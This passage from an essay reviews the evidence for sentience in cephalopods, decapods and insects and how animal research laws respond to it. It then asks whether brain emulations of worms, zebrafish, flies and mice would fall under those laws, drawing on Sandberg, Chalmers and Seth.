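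| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

An animal group's grade can depend on a single judgement. True crabs meet exactly five criteria, and if the reviewers had rated them "medium" for learning instead of "high", they would have fallen from strong to substantial evidence. The review's foreword puts caridean shrimps in the "substantial" category, although they meet only two criteria in the review's results. The reviewers call their scale a rule of thumb, and it is sensible to treat it as one.

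### Working squid through the scale

Squid illustrate the method well because the evidence about them is uneven. They do well on the first three criteria, which concern anatomy. Researchers have found nerve cells in squid fins that respond only to pressure strong enough to damage tissue. Squid also have large, complex brains, and signals from an injured fin travel along the nerve that leads to the brain. Nobody had yet traced those signals to the vertical lobe, the part of the brain most involved in learning and memory, so the reviewers settled for high confidence on the third criterion.

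They had only low confidence that drugs change how squid respond to harm. One study found that local anaesthetics suppressed activity in cephalopods' nerves, but did not link this to the animals' behaviour after injury.

The evidence on trade-offs is better, though ambiguous. In one experiment, researchers crushed part of the fins of 29 squid and watched where they swam in a school. When the injured squid saw a model of a predatory fish, they tended to move towards the centre. They may have valued safety more because they knew they were hurt, or the injury may only have made them more sensitive to threats. Because either explanation is possible, the reviewers gave this criterion a medium rating.

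Squid do worst on the criterion of tending their wounds. In another experiment, researchers cut an arm off each of eight squid, and none groomed or guarded the injury. They could probably have reached it, since they handled blindfolds placed close to it. The reviewers had low confidence that squid meet this criterion.

The direct evidence that squid learn is thin. Researchers trained three squid by giving them food for attacking a horizontal rectangle and an electric shock for attacking a vertical one. The squid attacked the horizontal shape in all 39 trials and the vertical one in 7 of 35. But the researchers rewarded every squid for attacking the horizontal shape, so the animals may just have found it easier to see. The reviewers still had high confidence that squid learn this way, mainly because octopuses and cuttlefish clearly do and it would be odd if squid did not.

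Finally, the reviewers found no experiment showing that injured squid seek out an anaesthetic. Squid therefore meet four criteria, which counts as substantial evidence. Three criteria are enough for that grade, so squid would keep it without the inference from octopuses and cuttlefish.

### The octopus experiment

Octopuses received their top grade largely because of one experiment, which Robyn Crook published in 2021. She placed Bock's pygmy octopuses in an apparatus with three chambers and noted which chamber each preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm in eight octopuses, and a harmless salt solution in seven others, and confined each to the chamber it had preferred.

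The octopuses injected with acid later avoided that chamber, while those injected with salt solution did not change their preference. Crook also gave some of the acid-injected octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and they came to prefer the chamber where they had felt its effects. Octopuses injected with only salt solution did not develop this preference when given lidocaine, so the animals were not just attracted to the drug.

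The injured octopuses also groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped away some of the skin. Crook recorded prolonged activity in the nerves connecting the arms to the brain. Lidocaine stopped both the grooming and the nerve activity.

A reflex could explain why an octopus pulls its arm away from acid, but not why it later avoids a room. Researchers use the same kind of test to study the unpleasant side of pain in mammals. Crook's study had only seven or eight animals in each group, all of one small species, yet it supports two of the eight criteria. Before it, nobody had shown convincingly that an anaesthetic changes how octopuses behave after an injury (criterion 4) or that injured octopuses value an anaesthetic (criterion 8). Without the study, octopuses would meet five criteria and rank level with true crabs.

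The reviewers were much stricter when a simpler explanation was available, as with a study of nine young cuttlefish. The researchers showed the cuttlefish a video of prey while producing vibrations like an approaching predator's. Hungry cuttlefish put up with more before fleeing when the threat was weak, as if they were weighing a meal against the danger. But hunger might have made them worse at detecting threats, as it does in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. The reviewers wanted an experiment that kept hunger and danger constant and varied only the quality of the food.

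### One species standing for many

There are about 750 species of cephalopod and 15,000 of decapod, and scientists have tested very few of them for signs of sentience. The reviewers therefore used experiments on a handful of species to grade whole groups. If they had required evidence for each species, they would have graded nearly every decapod "unknown".

Birch and colleagues defend generalising from tested species to untested ones by pointing out that we already do so with vertebrates. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, yet we don't treat sentience as an open question in every untested mammal. This argument seems right for two octopus species with similar brains, but it is less persuasive for their final recommendation, which generalises a second time. They advised the government to protect all cephalopods and all decapods, including nautiluses and penaeid shrimps,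 which meet one criterion each.

Nautiluses are the hardest case because their brains are simpler than those of octopuses and lack a vertical lobe, which may matter. The reviewers say that generalisations should stay "within reason", but they do not say how different an animal's brain can be before evidence from its relatives stops counting. Still, they had good reason not to limit protection to octopuses and true crabs, the groups that scientists have studied most, because an animal should not lose protection just because nobody has paid for the research.

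Birch, the review's lead author, has since drawn narrower lines. His 2024 book does not list nautiluses as either sentience candidates or investigation priorities. He accepts one suborder of decapods as candidates, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and many shrimps, but treats the other, which includes penaeid shrimps, as an investigation priority. The British sentience act therefore covers some animals that he would not now call candidates. The act and his view are compatible, because a legislator may want a simple boundary with a margin for error, but the act is a poor guide to exactly which animals he considers candidates.

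### When nobody has looked

The reviewers never treat missing evidence as evidence that an animal cannot feel. A low rating means that the research is thin, so a group's rating partly reflects how much scientists have studied it. They have studied octopuses and true crabs a lot, but penaeid shrimps hardly at all.

One could object that this makes it too hard for an animal to fail, since Birch and colleagues did not reach high confidence that any of their ten groups failed any criterion. They explain that the government had chosen cephalopods and decapods because these animals already seemed plausible candidates for sentience, and that jellyfish might well have failed. They also say that we should not assume sentience in animals that scientists have repeatedly and carefully investigated without finding convincing signs of it.

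However, the objection seems to have some force, because the experimenters looked for wound-tending in squid that could apparently reach their wounds and did not find it. The reviewers give squid the same low rating for wound-tending as they give spiny lobsters. Squid might still feel pain without tending a wound, since an injury makes them more sensitive all over their bodies and may put them into a general state of alarm. But if we accept explanations of this kind for every negative result, it is hard to know what would count as failing the test.

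Another difficulty is that the scale weights every criterion equally. Nicola Clayton, a Cambridge professor of comparative cognition who wrote the foreword, suggests that some criteria are more convincing than others and that criteria 4 and 8 may tend to be met together, because both concern painkillers. Crook's experiment supports that link, since it supplied decisive evidence for both. Learning may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since people appear to learn some simple associations unconsciously.

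The reviewers agree that the criteria are unequal and regard the eighth as especially compelling. They decided against numerical weights because these would be partly arbitrary. That is fair, but counting every criterion as one is also a choice of weights. It may be best to look at which criteria a group meets before looking at its grade. For example, true crabs and octopuses differ by only two criteria, but one of them is the eighth.

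Some sceptics would reject the whole exercise because invertebrates have nothing like the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain most closely linked to conscious experience. For this reason, a few scientists doubt that even fish feel pain. Birch and colleagues reply that a cephalopod's eye is built quite differently from a mammal's, yet nobody infers that cephalopods cannot see. The comparison shows that different structures can do the same job, but it is far easier to test whether an octopus sees than whether it suffers.

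The reviewers also concede that an animal could in principle meet all eight criteria and feel nothing. They think it unreasonable to demand proof when the possible harm is severe, which was also the argument for protecting the octopus in 1993. How legislators respond to the review depends mainly on whether they accept that argument. Those who want the law to wait for certainty will find the review unconvincing however many criteria an animal meets, while those who accept a precautionary standard can argue about where to set it.

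### The British amendment

The government acted on the review as soon as it came out. The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]* (2021) records that Lord Benyon put forward an amendment on 19 November 2021 to add cephalopods and decapods to the definition of an animal. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) announced the decision the same day. The bill became law in 2022.

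Later statements of the review's findings were less careful than the review itself. In the review, the evidence of sentience is strong or very strong only for octopuses and true crabs, and there is almost none for nautiluses and penaeid shrimps. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, written by the reviewers themselves, says they found "strong and diverse evidence" of sentience in both cephalopods and decapods. Lord Goldsmith, the animal welfare minister, went further. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, a notice that shares the review's title, quotes him as saying that "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". Molluscs include snails and oysters, which the reviewers had not been asked to assess.

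The amendment did not alter the 1986 act on experiments, so it changed nothing in laboratories. Birch and colleagues had recommended that "UK animal welfare law" treat cephalopods and decapods as sentient, naming the Animal Welfare Act 2006 and any future law on sentience. They did not specifically recommend changing the 1986 act, though their reasoning clearly applies to it. They found no dramatic difference between the evidence on the two groups, and advised that a welfare law that includes one should include the other.

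### Insects and worms

The eight criteria are not specific to sea creatures. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, including two of the LSE reviewers, applied them to insects in *Can Insects Feel Pain?* (2022). They concluded that adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six criteria. That is strong evidence on the LSE scale, and one more criterion than true crabs had met a year earlier. Adults of most of the other insect orders examined met three or four, and beetles met fewer. They found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, just as the LSE review had found none for crabs and octopuses.

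Gibbons and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that was missing for cuttlefish. In a 2022 study, they let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C, and varied the strength of the sugar solution. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones offered plenty of sugar, but used them more as the sugar in the unheated ones became weaker. The bees relied on colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, so their avoidance was not just a reflex response to heat. In a 2024 study, Gibbons and colleagues touched bumblebees on one antenna with a hot probe. The bees groomed that antenna more than the other, a result that bears on the sixth criterion.

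These results are about as good as much of the evidence that persuaded the British government to protect decapods, and they have the same weaknesses. An experiment on bumblebees has to represent a very large and varied class of animals, and a bee could conceivably weigh heat against sugar without feeling anything.

Birch classifies adult insects as sentience candidates, along with crabs and octopuses, and puts nematode worms, snails and slugs one step below, as investigation priorities. He does not base the distinction on brain size, since he thinks brain size and sentience don't always go together. An animal can also be a candidate without evidence of pain if it shows sophisticated learning, attention, working memory or planning, because it might have good and bad experiences without being able to feel pain.

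Birch is more cautious about young animals. He classes fruit fly larvae only as an investigation priority, and he wants further research on vertebrates to concentrate on juveniles and larvae. The laws on experiments use independent feeding as the test for young fish, but Birch argues that we do not yet know enough about larvae to be confident where sentience starts.

### How long the law took

The delays between evidence and law range from a few days to more than twenty years.

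| Evidence | Change in the law | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| British advice on the common octopus, 1992 | Protection in British experiments, 1993 | About 1 year |
| EFSA opinion, December 2005 | EU directive covering cephalopods, September 2010 | 4 years 9 months |
| EFSA opinion, December 2005 | Deadline for national laws on cephalopods, November 2012 | Almost 7 years |
| EFSA opinion, December 2005 | EU protection for decapods in experiments | None after more than 20 years |
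| LSE review, November 2021 | Government amendment to the sentience bill, November 2021 | Same month |
| LSE review, November 2021 | British protection for decapods in experiments | None by May 2026, after 4½ years |

The strength of the evidence explains little of this. The same British review led to a change within the month in one law and no change in another, and the same EFSA opinion helped cephalopods but not decapods. The fast British change was easier because a suitable bill was already before Parliament. It also imposed little burden, because the sentience act requires ministers to consider animals when they make policy but places no duties on laboratories or fishing boats. Adding crabs to a research law would mean licences, training and inspections for everyone who experiments on them.

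In December 2021, sixteen years after the EFSA opinion appeared, Eurogroup for Animals still cited it in *Decapod Crustaceans and Cephalopod Molluscs in EU Animal Welfare Legislation* while calling for European standards for transporting, farming and slaughtering decapods. Legislators have so far done even less for insects. None of the research laws compared above protects fruit flies, although the 2022 review found more evidence of pain in flies than the LSE reviewers had found in crabs.

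## Where the existing lines fall on the brains being simulated

The animal research laws of the EU, Britain, Switzerland and the United States do not cover a computer model of a brain. The EU directive applies to "live" vertebrates and cephalopods, and a program is not alive and is not a vertebrate or cephalopod. Even if a court accepted that a running model of a mouse brain was alive, it would still have to find that the model was a vertebrate, though the model has neither a mouse's body nor its ancestry.

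Britain's 1986 act leaves less room for argument, because an animal no longer counts as "living" once researchers have removed and sliced its brain. This holds even if the model preserves whatever mattered about the brain, since the act concerns the organ and does not mention the information in it.

Ministers can add invertebrates to the two British lists, but they could not use those powers to cover brain emulations. The 2022 act's phrase, "invertebrates of any description", is broad enough for snails, spiders or fruit flies, but a program is not an invertebrate. Even if a minister stretched the power to cover a model of a fly, it would not cover a model of a fish, because fish are vertebrates.

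The laws still apply to the animals that supply the data, but the directive gives the authority no power to regulate the model that a laboratory later builds from its recordings.

Whether or not it would be justified, legislators could class each model with the species whose brain it copies. The existing lists would then sort the current models in some unexpected ways, depending on how far each model has progressed.

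### The worm

Researchers have mapped the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans* more often than that of any other animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, there are about ten of these maps, called connectomes, covering both sexes and several stages of development. Even between two worms of the same age, 40 to 50% of the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal, can differ.

One of the most complete models is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It represents 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Sensory signals change the neurons' activity, the activity moves the muscles, and the movement changes the next signals. The digital worm zigzags along chemical gradients much as a real one does. When the modellers removed the connections between neurons, activity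 across the network broke down and the worm no longer moved forward properly.

BAAIWorm leaves out more than half the neurons and nearly all of the worm's other behaviour. Like every other worm model in the survey, it also omits neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act between neurons with no direct connection. The worm has over 300, and they seem to matter. Randi and colleagues measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that they often did not follow the wiring.

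Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the worms' biology, so the networks are simulations rather than emulations. The best networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The zebrafish larva

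A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, and an adult has about 10 million. Researchers typically study larvae 5 to 7 days after fertilisation because they are transparent at that age, so a microscope can image the whole brain. They also still breathe through their skin, so researchers can hold them still in a gel without paralysing or anaesthetising them.

Recordings of the larval brain are further along than maps of its wiring. One group filmed more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for about two hours while the fish reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light, but at only about one frame a second, far too slow to catch individual spikes. Svara and colleagues imaged the brain of a 5 dpf larva in enough detail to show its synapses. Software has traced the neurons, but people were still correcting its errors when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025. They expected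 a connectome of the filmed larva within about a year, which would give modellers the activity and the wiring of the same fish.

For now, zebrafish models cover particular circuits or behaviours. Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled some 3,000 neurons in the brainstem that help hold the eyes in position. Their model, based on the wiring of one fish, correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed among neurons in 20 others. Another model, simZFish, has a body with seven segments and two cameras for eyes, and can hold its place in a current by tracking how its surroundings appear to move. A robot with the same controller also held its place in real water. But simZFish treats whole populations of neurons as single units, so it reproduces the behaviour while simulating much less than the fish's whole brain.

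Schons writes that basic models already include all the neurons of a larval zebrafish. The longer survey, which he co-wrote, says that zebrafish models generally do not cover the whole brain, and its examples support this. The model that covers the most of the brain predicts future frames of the two-hour film directly from earlier ones and does not model the fish's wiring or body.

### The fruit fly

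Of the four animals, only the fruit fly has both a complete map of a large brain and a working model built on nearly all of it. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model, which contains more than 127,400 neurons and some 50 million synapses, in 2024. The sugar experiment described earlier used this model.

Every neuron in the model follows the same simple threshold equation, in which the sum of its inputs slowly leaks away. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the next one. The modellers had to choose only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

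Shiu and colleagues then stimulated other taste neurons, and touch neurons in the antennae, and silenced individual neurons to see which ones mattered. They compared the results with experiments on real flies, and 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. They had tuned the model on feeding, so its success with grooming, which uses a different circuit, is the more independent test. Shuffling the strengths of the connections changed the activity considerably, which suggests that the activity depended heavily on the fly's actual wiring.

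The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas many neurons in a living fly fire all the time. It does not simulate learning or hunger, and it represents dopamine as a simple "on" signal. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet built a model of the whole fly brain in which every neuron has at least its normal background activity.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the survey, requires a minimal brain emulation to have nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, neurons at least as detailed as Shiu's, and activity on the timescale of spikes. The fly model meets most of these conditions but falls short on cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others.

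Whether the model covers the "whole brain" depends on the version of the survey. The full survey sets the threshold at 90% of neurons, while the web summary sets it at 95% of both neurons and brain volume. If a fly has 140,000 neurons, the model contains about 91% of them and meets only the full survey's threshold. A statute that used "whole brain" without a number would lead to the same dispute.

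Shiu also co-authored the survey, and the web summary discloses that he holds equity in Eon Systems, where he is head of engineering. The survey's account of his model is therefore not fully independent, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems gave the model a virtual body. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team combined Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system and a published 87-joint model of the fly's body. The software passes signals from the body to the brain and back every 15 milliseconds.

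The connection from brain to body is the weak point. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the nervous system. Eon uses only a few of them, such as two that steer the fly and another that sets its forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, move the legs. The visual model is connected, but Eon describes its signals as somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does.

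Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but by making it Eon also concedes that the brain model does not produce the walking. According to Eon, the brain model influences when the fly grooms and feeds, how fast it moves forward and which way it turns, while the trained controllers work out the leg movements.

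Neuroscientists outside the company were unconvinced that the fly's wiring mattered much. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested connecting a randomly wired brain to see whether it behaves the same. Eon reports no such test in its post. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, while Eon describes imitation training and hand-set connections. The objection applies either way, because training can compensate for a brain with the wrong wiring.

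*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay responding to the announcement, raises the related problem that the model seems to lack a spinal cord. The fly's equivalent is the ventral nerve cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in males. Eon lists adding it as a useful next step. Shiu accepts that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

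The dispute is partly about words, since nobody has agreed what a developer must show before claiming to have emulated an animal. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the brain-emulation group Carboncopies, calls for careful definitions, success criteria and ways of validating a model. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying fidelity. A tripwire set at the first emulation of a species would need a similar framework, preferably one not written by the company being tested.

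### The mouse

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. One of them has five years and two electron microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes.

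The best-documented model of mouse cortex is the Allen Institute's column of visual cortex, which Billeh and colleagues built in 2020. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones that keep the neurons at the column's edge from behaving oddly. Together they equal about 0.3% of a mouse's neurons. The modellers inferred most of the wiring from statistics, because the connectome did not exist. They could use a film as input by converting it into the signals that visual cortex normally receives.

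They tuned the model's connections to match the firing rates of real neurons, then compared how the model and the real neurons responded to moving stripes, including which directions different types of neuron preferred. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. But in 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not reproduce the flow of electrical current through the layers of the cortex. They improved the match by changing the strengths of some connections and adding feedback from other areas, which showed that the original model had produced plausible firing with a partly wrong circuit.

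Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025. They trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching natural films, along with the animals' pupil movements and running speed. The network predicts how individual neurons will respond to new films, and its artificial neurons developed preferences for the angle of lines similar to those of the real neurons. But they did not build the mouse's wiring into it, so it may predict a mouse's visual cortex very well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

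None of these models is close to a whole mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect any readily foreseeable technology to record all of a mouse's neurons at once, because light scatters too much in deep tissue. Researchers building a full emulation would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, a method they still have to prove in smaller animals.

### The four animals on the lists

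The table shows the status each model would have if it took on the status of the animal it copies.

| Animal modelled | Neurons | EU directive and UK 1986 act | UK 2022 act | US Animal Welfare Act | US Public Health Service policy | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult | 300 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 dpf | 100,000 | Inside once it feeds independently | Inside, with no age rule | Outside | Inside | Inside, subject to the ordinance's age rule |
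| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Mouse, adult | 70 million | Inside | Inside | Outside if bred for research | Inside | Inside |

The fly is outside every list, although its brain has about 40% more neurons than the zebrafish larva's. Neuron counts are a poor measure of sentience, so this difference alone does not make the fly's exclusion an error. But the fly also does more. Zanichelli and colleagues describe adult flies that court, fight, remember the outcomes of past fights and have stable individual habits, while a zebrafish's memory and individuality are limited at 5 or 6 days post-fertilization. The larva is covered because it is a vertebrate. An emulation of the fly could therefore be more capable than one of the larva and still escape review.

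Classifying a model by species also assumes that it copies only one species. The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex, which has 4.2 million neurons, fills gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice. Mixing species hardly matters here, because the lists treat rats and mice alike, but it would matter for a model that combined a fly's wiring with measurements from a fish.

### How old is a simulated fish?

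The usual age range for zebrafish research starts at about 5 days post-fertilization (dpf), which is also when European protection usually starts. Svara and colleagues imaged the brain of a 5 dpf larva, right at that threshold.

The legal test is whether the larva feeds independently, and a program never feeds, so regulators would have to ask whether the source animal was feeding when researchers recorded or killed it. That works for a model built from one fish, but simZFish draws on neural recordings from 12 fish and behavioural recordings from 38, and the first worm connectome combined several adults with a larva. If some of a model's source fish were four days old and others six, the test would not settle which side of the line the model falls on. A model that cannot develop stays at the age of its source however long it runs, but one that can develop would eventually cross the line.

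A developer could avoid the rule by using a four-day-old fish. The fish would not yet be able to learn to ignore repeated stimuli, which larvae start to do at about five days after fertilization. But it could already swim and dart away from danger, which may be enough for a demonstration. An American laboratory with Public Health Service money would still be covered, because that agency's policy applies to fish from hatching.

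### Which animal would come first

In May 2026, Muir reported for the Allen Institute on estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly could be three to eight years away, between 2029 and 2034. Such estimates come from people who want the work done, so they may be optimistic.

It is hard to say whether the fly or the fish will be emulated first. Modellers already have a map of the fly's wiring, but the air tubes in its brain scatter light, which makes it hard to film every neuron. The fish is easier to film, but the map of its wiring is unfinished. If the fly comes first, a rule based on the European list would not apply to it, and the first emulation to trigger the rule would be of a fish larva about a week old.

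The mouse would come much later, because it has 700 times as many neurons as the larva and Schons's five-year estimate covers only the map. A rule that followed European law would therefore require regulators to decide what a simulated fish larva is owed years before they faced the same question about a mouse.

A rule based on the US Animal Welfare Act would not apply to the worm, the fly or the fish. It would also exclude a mouse or rat emulation if the source animal was bred for research, so the first emulation to trigger the rule might be a monkey. A model made from a wild-caught mouse would be covered even if it were identical to one made from a laboratory mouse, a distinction that makes little sense for software. The Public Health Service policy would cover both mouse models, except at companies that receive no Public Health Service funding.

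These dates assume that only a whole brain counts. If a model of part of a brain were enough, Billeh and colleagues would already have crossed the European line with the model of a column of mouse cortex they published in 2020.

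## Whether a simulation inherits the standing of its species

If we class a brain model with the animal it copies, we assume that evidence about the animal is also evidence about the model. That kind of assumption is reasonable between animals of one species. Robyn Crook's results with a handful of pygmy octopuses are also evidence about untested ones, because they share the same ancestors, arm nerves and chemistry. If lidocaine relieved something unpleasant in one, it would probably do so in another.

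We can draw this conclusion without knowing which shared property lets an octopus feel. It may be the wiring, the chemistry, the fact that the cells are alive, or something nobody has thought of. An untested octopus has all of them, so it has whichever one matters.

An emulated octopus shares with real octopuses only the features that its makers chose to copy and managed to measure, chiefly which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how each one responds to its inputs. It has no ancestors or living tissue. The evidence about sentience in real octopuses extends to a good enough copy if sentience depends on how the brain is organised, but the copy might feel nothing if sentience depends on something the makers left out.

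### Sandberg's principle

Under Sandberg's 2014 principle of analogy, people who do not know whether an emulated system can suffer should assume that it "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Sandberg does not claim that an emulated mouse feels pain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach.

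The argument's three premises are that it is wrong to make an animal suffer unnecessarily, that a faithful emulation of the animal might suffer as the animal does, and that needless caution is a smaller mistake than needless cruelty. Most people accept the first, and Britain protected the common octopus on the basis of the third. The second is controversial, and it is plausible only if the emulation is very good. Sandberg's own definition, quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014), requires an internal causal structure "essentially the same as the original brain".

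Sandberg also lists the conditions that must hold for anyone to build an emulation, and *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reproduces the list. Some are philosophical, such as that minds are physical and depend on how a system functions. Others are empirical, such as that a computer can calculate what the brain's components do. There must also be a "scale separation", meaning that a modeller can get the behaviour of neurons right without tracking every molecule inside them. Sandberg regards emulation research partly as a way to test these conditions, so he leaves open that some will fail.

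The default of treating an emulation as the animal can also fail for a particular model. When Ars Technica asked Sandberg what evidence would count against it, he said that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that the model was not close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model was probably not conscious, but he found that case more worrying, because a model that can have something like a seizure is getting closer to a brain. In both examples, a developer rebuts the default by showing that the copy is bad. Nobody could do this for a good copy, so anyone who thinks that software can never feel will find the default too cautious no matter how much data researchers collect.

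Sandberg also makes an argument that does not depend on fidelity. He writes that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse has the same cruel impulse. That may be true, but it concerns the person doing the pinching. The argument would apply equally to a convincing cartoon mouse, so it cannot help us decide which emulations might be hurt.

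Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, the legal line between protected and unprotected species extends to emulations as a precaution, and an emulation loses its protection if it turns out to be a poor likeness of the animal. But a law that copied this line would also copy its faults, leaving an emulated fruit fly as unprotected as a real one. The principle is about how we ought to treat animals, so applying it through existing law gives the right answer only where that law already treats them as we ought to.

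### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post, makes the stronger claim that brain emulations would clearly have moral standing, because the features that matter are computational rather than biological. The best-known argument for a similar claim is in *Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2014).

In one thought experiment, surgeons replace a neuron in a person's brain with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one at a time. Chalmers calls the result a functional isomorph of the original brain, meaning that it has the same pattern of internal causes in a different material.

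The person's experience must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout. If it vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular component, we can imagine them replacing that component in ten smaller pieces. Either the experience fades over the ten pieces, or it vanishes with one of them, and we can divide that piece too. Repeating this leaves either gradual fading or a single minute part that makes the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers thinks the second is extremely unlikely.

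If the experience fades, at some stage the person must, for example, see only in black and white while still describing a sunset fluently and sincerely believing that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that the experience stays, and that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", a property that any system with the right causal organisation has, whatever its material. He thinks consciousness is like being a computer, since a simulated computer really is a computer, and unlike wetness, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

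The argument requires each device in the copy to match its neuron perfectly. Any other part that affects how the brain works, including parts smaller than a neuron, must be matched just as closely. A computer must also be able to calculate all of this, which Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument. The fly model that gives every neuron the same simple equation falls far short of this standard. The argument does not apply at all to a network that only predicts a mouse's neural activity, because nobody could produce such a network by replacing parts of a mouse's brain with equivalents.

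The argument also leaves open how much error an emulation could contain and still feel something. Real brains tolerate a good deal of damage, so it would be surprising if one slightly wrong neuron stopped an emulation from feeling anything. But that is a further assumption, and applying the argument to any real emulation will depend on it.

Applying the argument to animals raises a different problem. Fading seems absurd in a person because the person would be badly mistaken about their own mind. A fly reports nothing, and it may have no beliefs about its experience that could be mistaken. If its experience faded while surgeons replaced its neurons, nothing would be as strange as a person insisting that a grey sunset is red. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of, can reply that if organisation is enough for experience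 in people, it would be odd if flies needed something more. That reply seems reasonable, but it works only if the argument succeeds for people, and it doesn't show whether flies have any experience to preserve.

If Chalmers is right, the species line carries over in full to a sufficiently faithful emulation. A perfect emulation of a mouse would then have as good a claim to protection as the mouse, and anyone who would protect only one of them would need a reason other than a difference in what they feel.

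### Whether it has to be alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the University of Sussex neuroscientist Seth argues that consciousness is probably a property only of living systems, and perhaps not of all of them. He does not say that life must be based on carbon, but he doubts that a program on a conventional computer could be conscious, and without consciousness it could not feel pain or pleasure.

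One of his two criticisms of the replacement argument, taken from the philosopher Ned Block, is that it begs the question. If experience depends on living neurons, then it changes as the surgeons remove them, and it could change without the person noticing. People do miss large changes in what they see, so this possibility shouldn't be dismissed as a trick.

Seth's other criticism is that nobody could make the perfect replacement parts. Nitric oxide, which many neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some of a neuron's spikes also seem to help maintain the cell by protecting it from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If silicon parts would inevitably behave differently, the person with the replaced brain would too, and we would no longer have reason to think that their experience had survived.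 Seth doesn't think we can get around this by imagining perfect parts, because he doubts that imagining things that cannot exist can teach us much about the actual world.

Seth's positive case starts from the fact that living things must maintain themselves. A cell continually rebuilds its own materials and boundary, unlike a car factory, which does not make itself. He argues that brains evolved to predict and control the state of the body, and that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of that control. This argument bears more directly on sentience than on other capacities such as colour vision. A computer running an emulated mouse has no body of its own to keep alive, and the hunger in the program does not correspond to any shortage of food.

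Simulating a process is also different from carrying it out. Chomanski quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that because brain cells obey the laws of physics, a computer can simulate them as precisely as we like, and that we must consider that such a simulation may be conscious. Seth would answer that a computer can also simulate a storm or a stomach, yet nothing gets wet and no food is digested. A brain simulation is sure to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is disputed.

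Functionalists can reply that the comparison with stomachs assumes their view is false. Chalmers admits that we have no idea how silicon could produce experience, but says that we have no idea how neurons do it either, and that he knows of no difference in principle between them. A programmer can add equations for nitric oxide and protective spikes, so those examples show that an emulation needs more detail, not that it must be alive.

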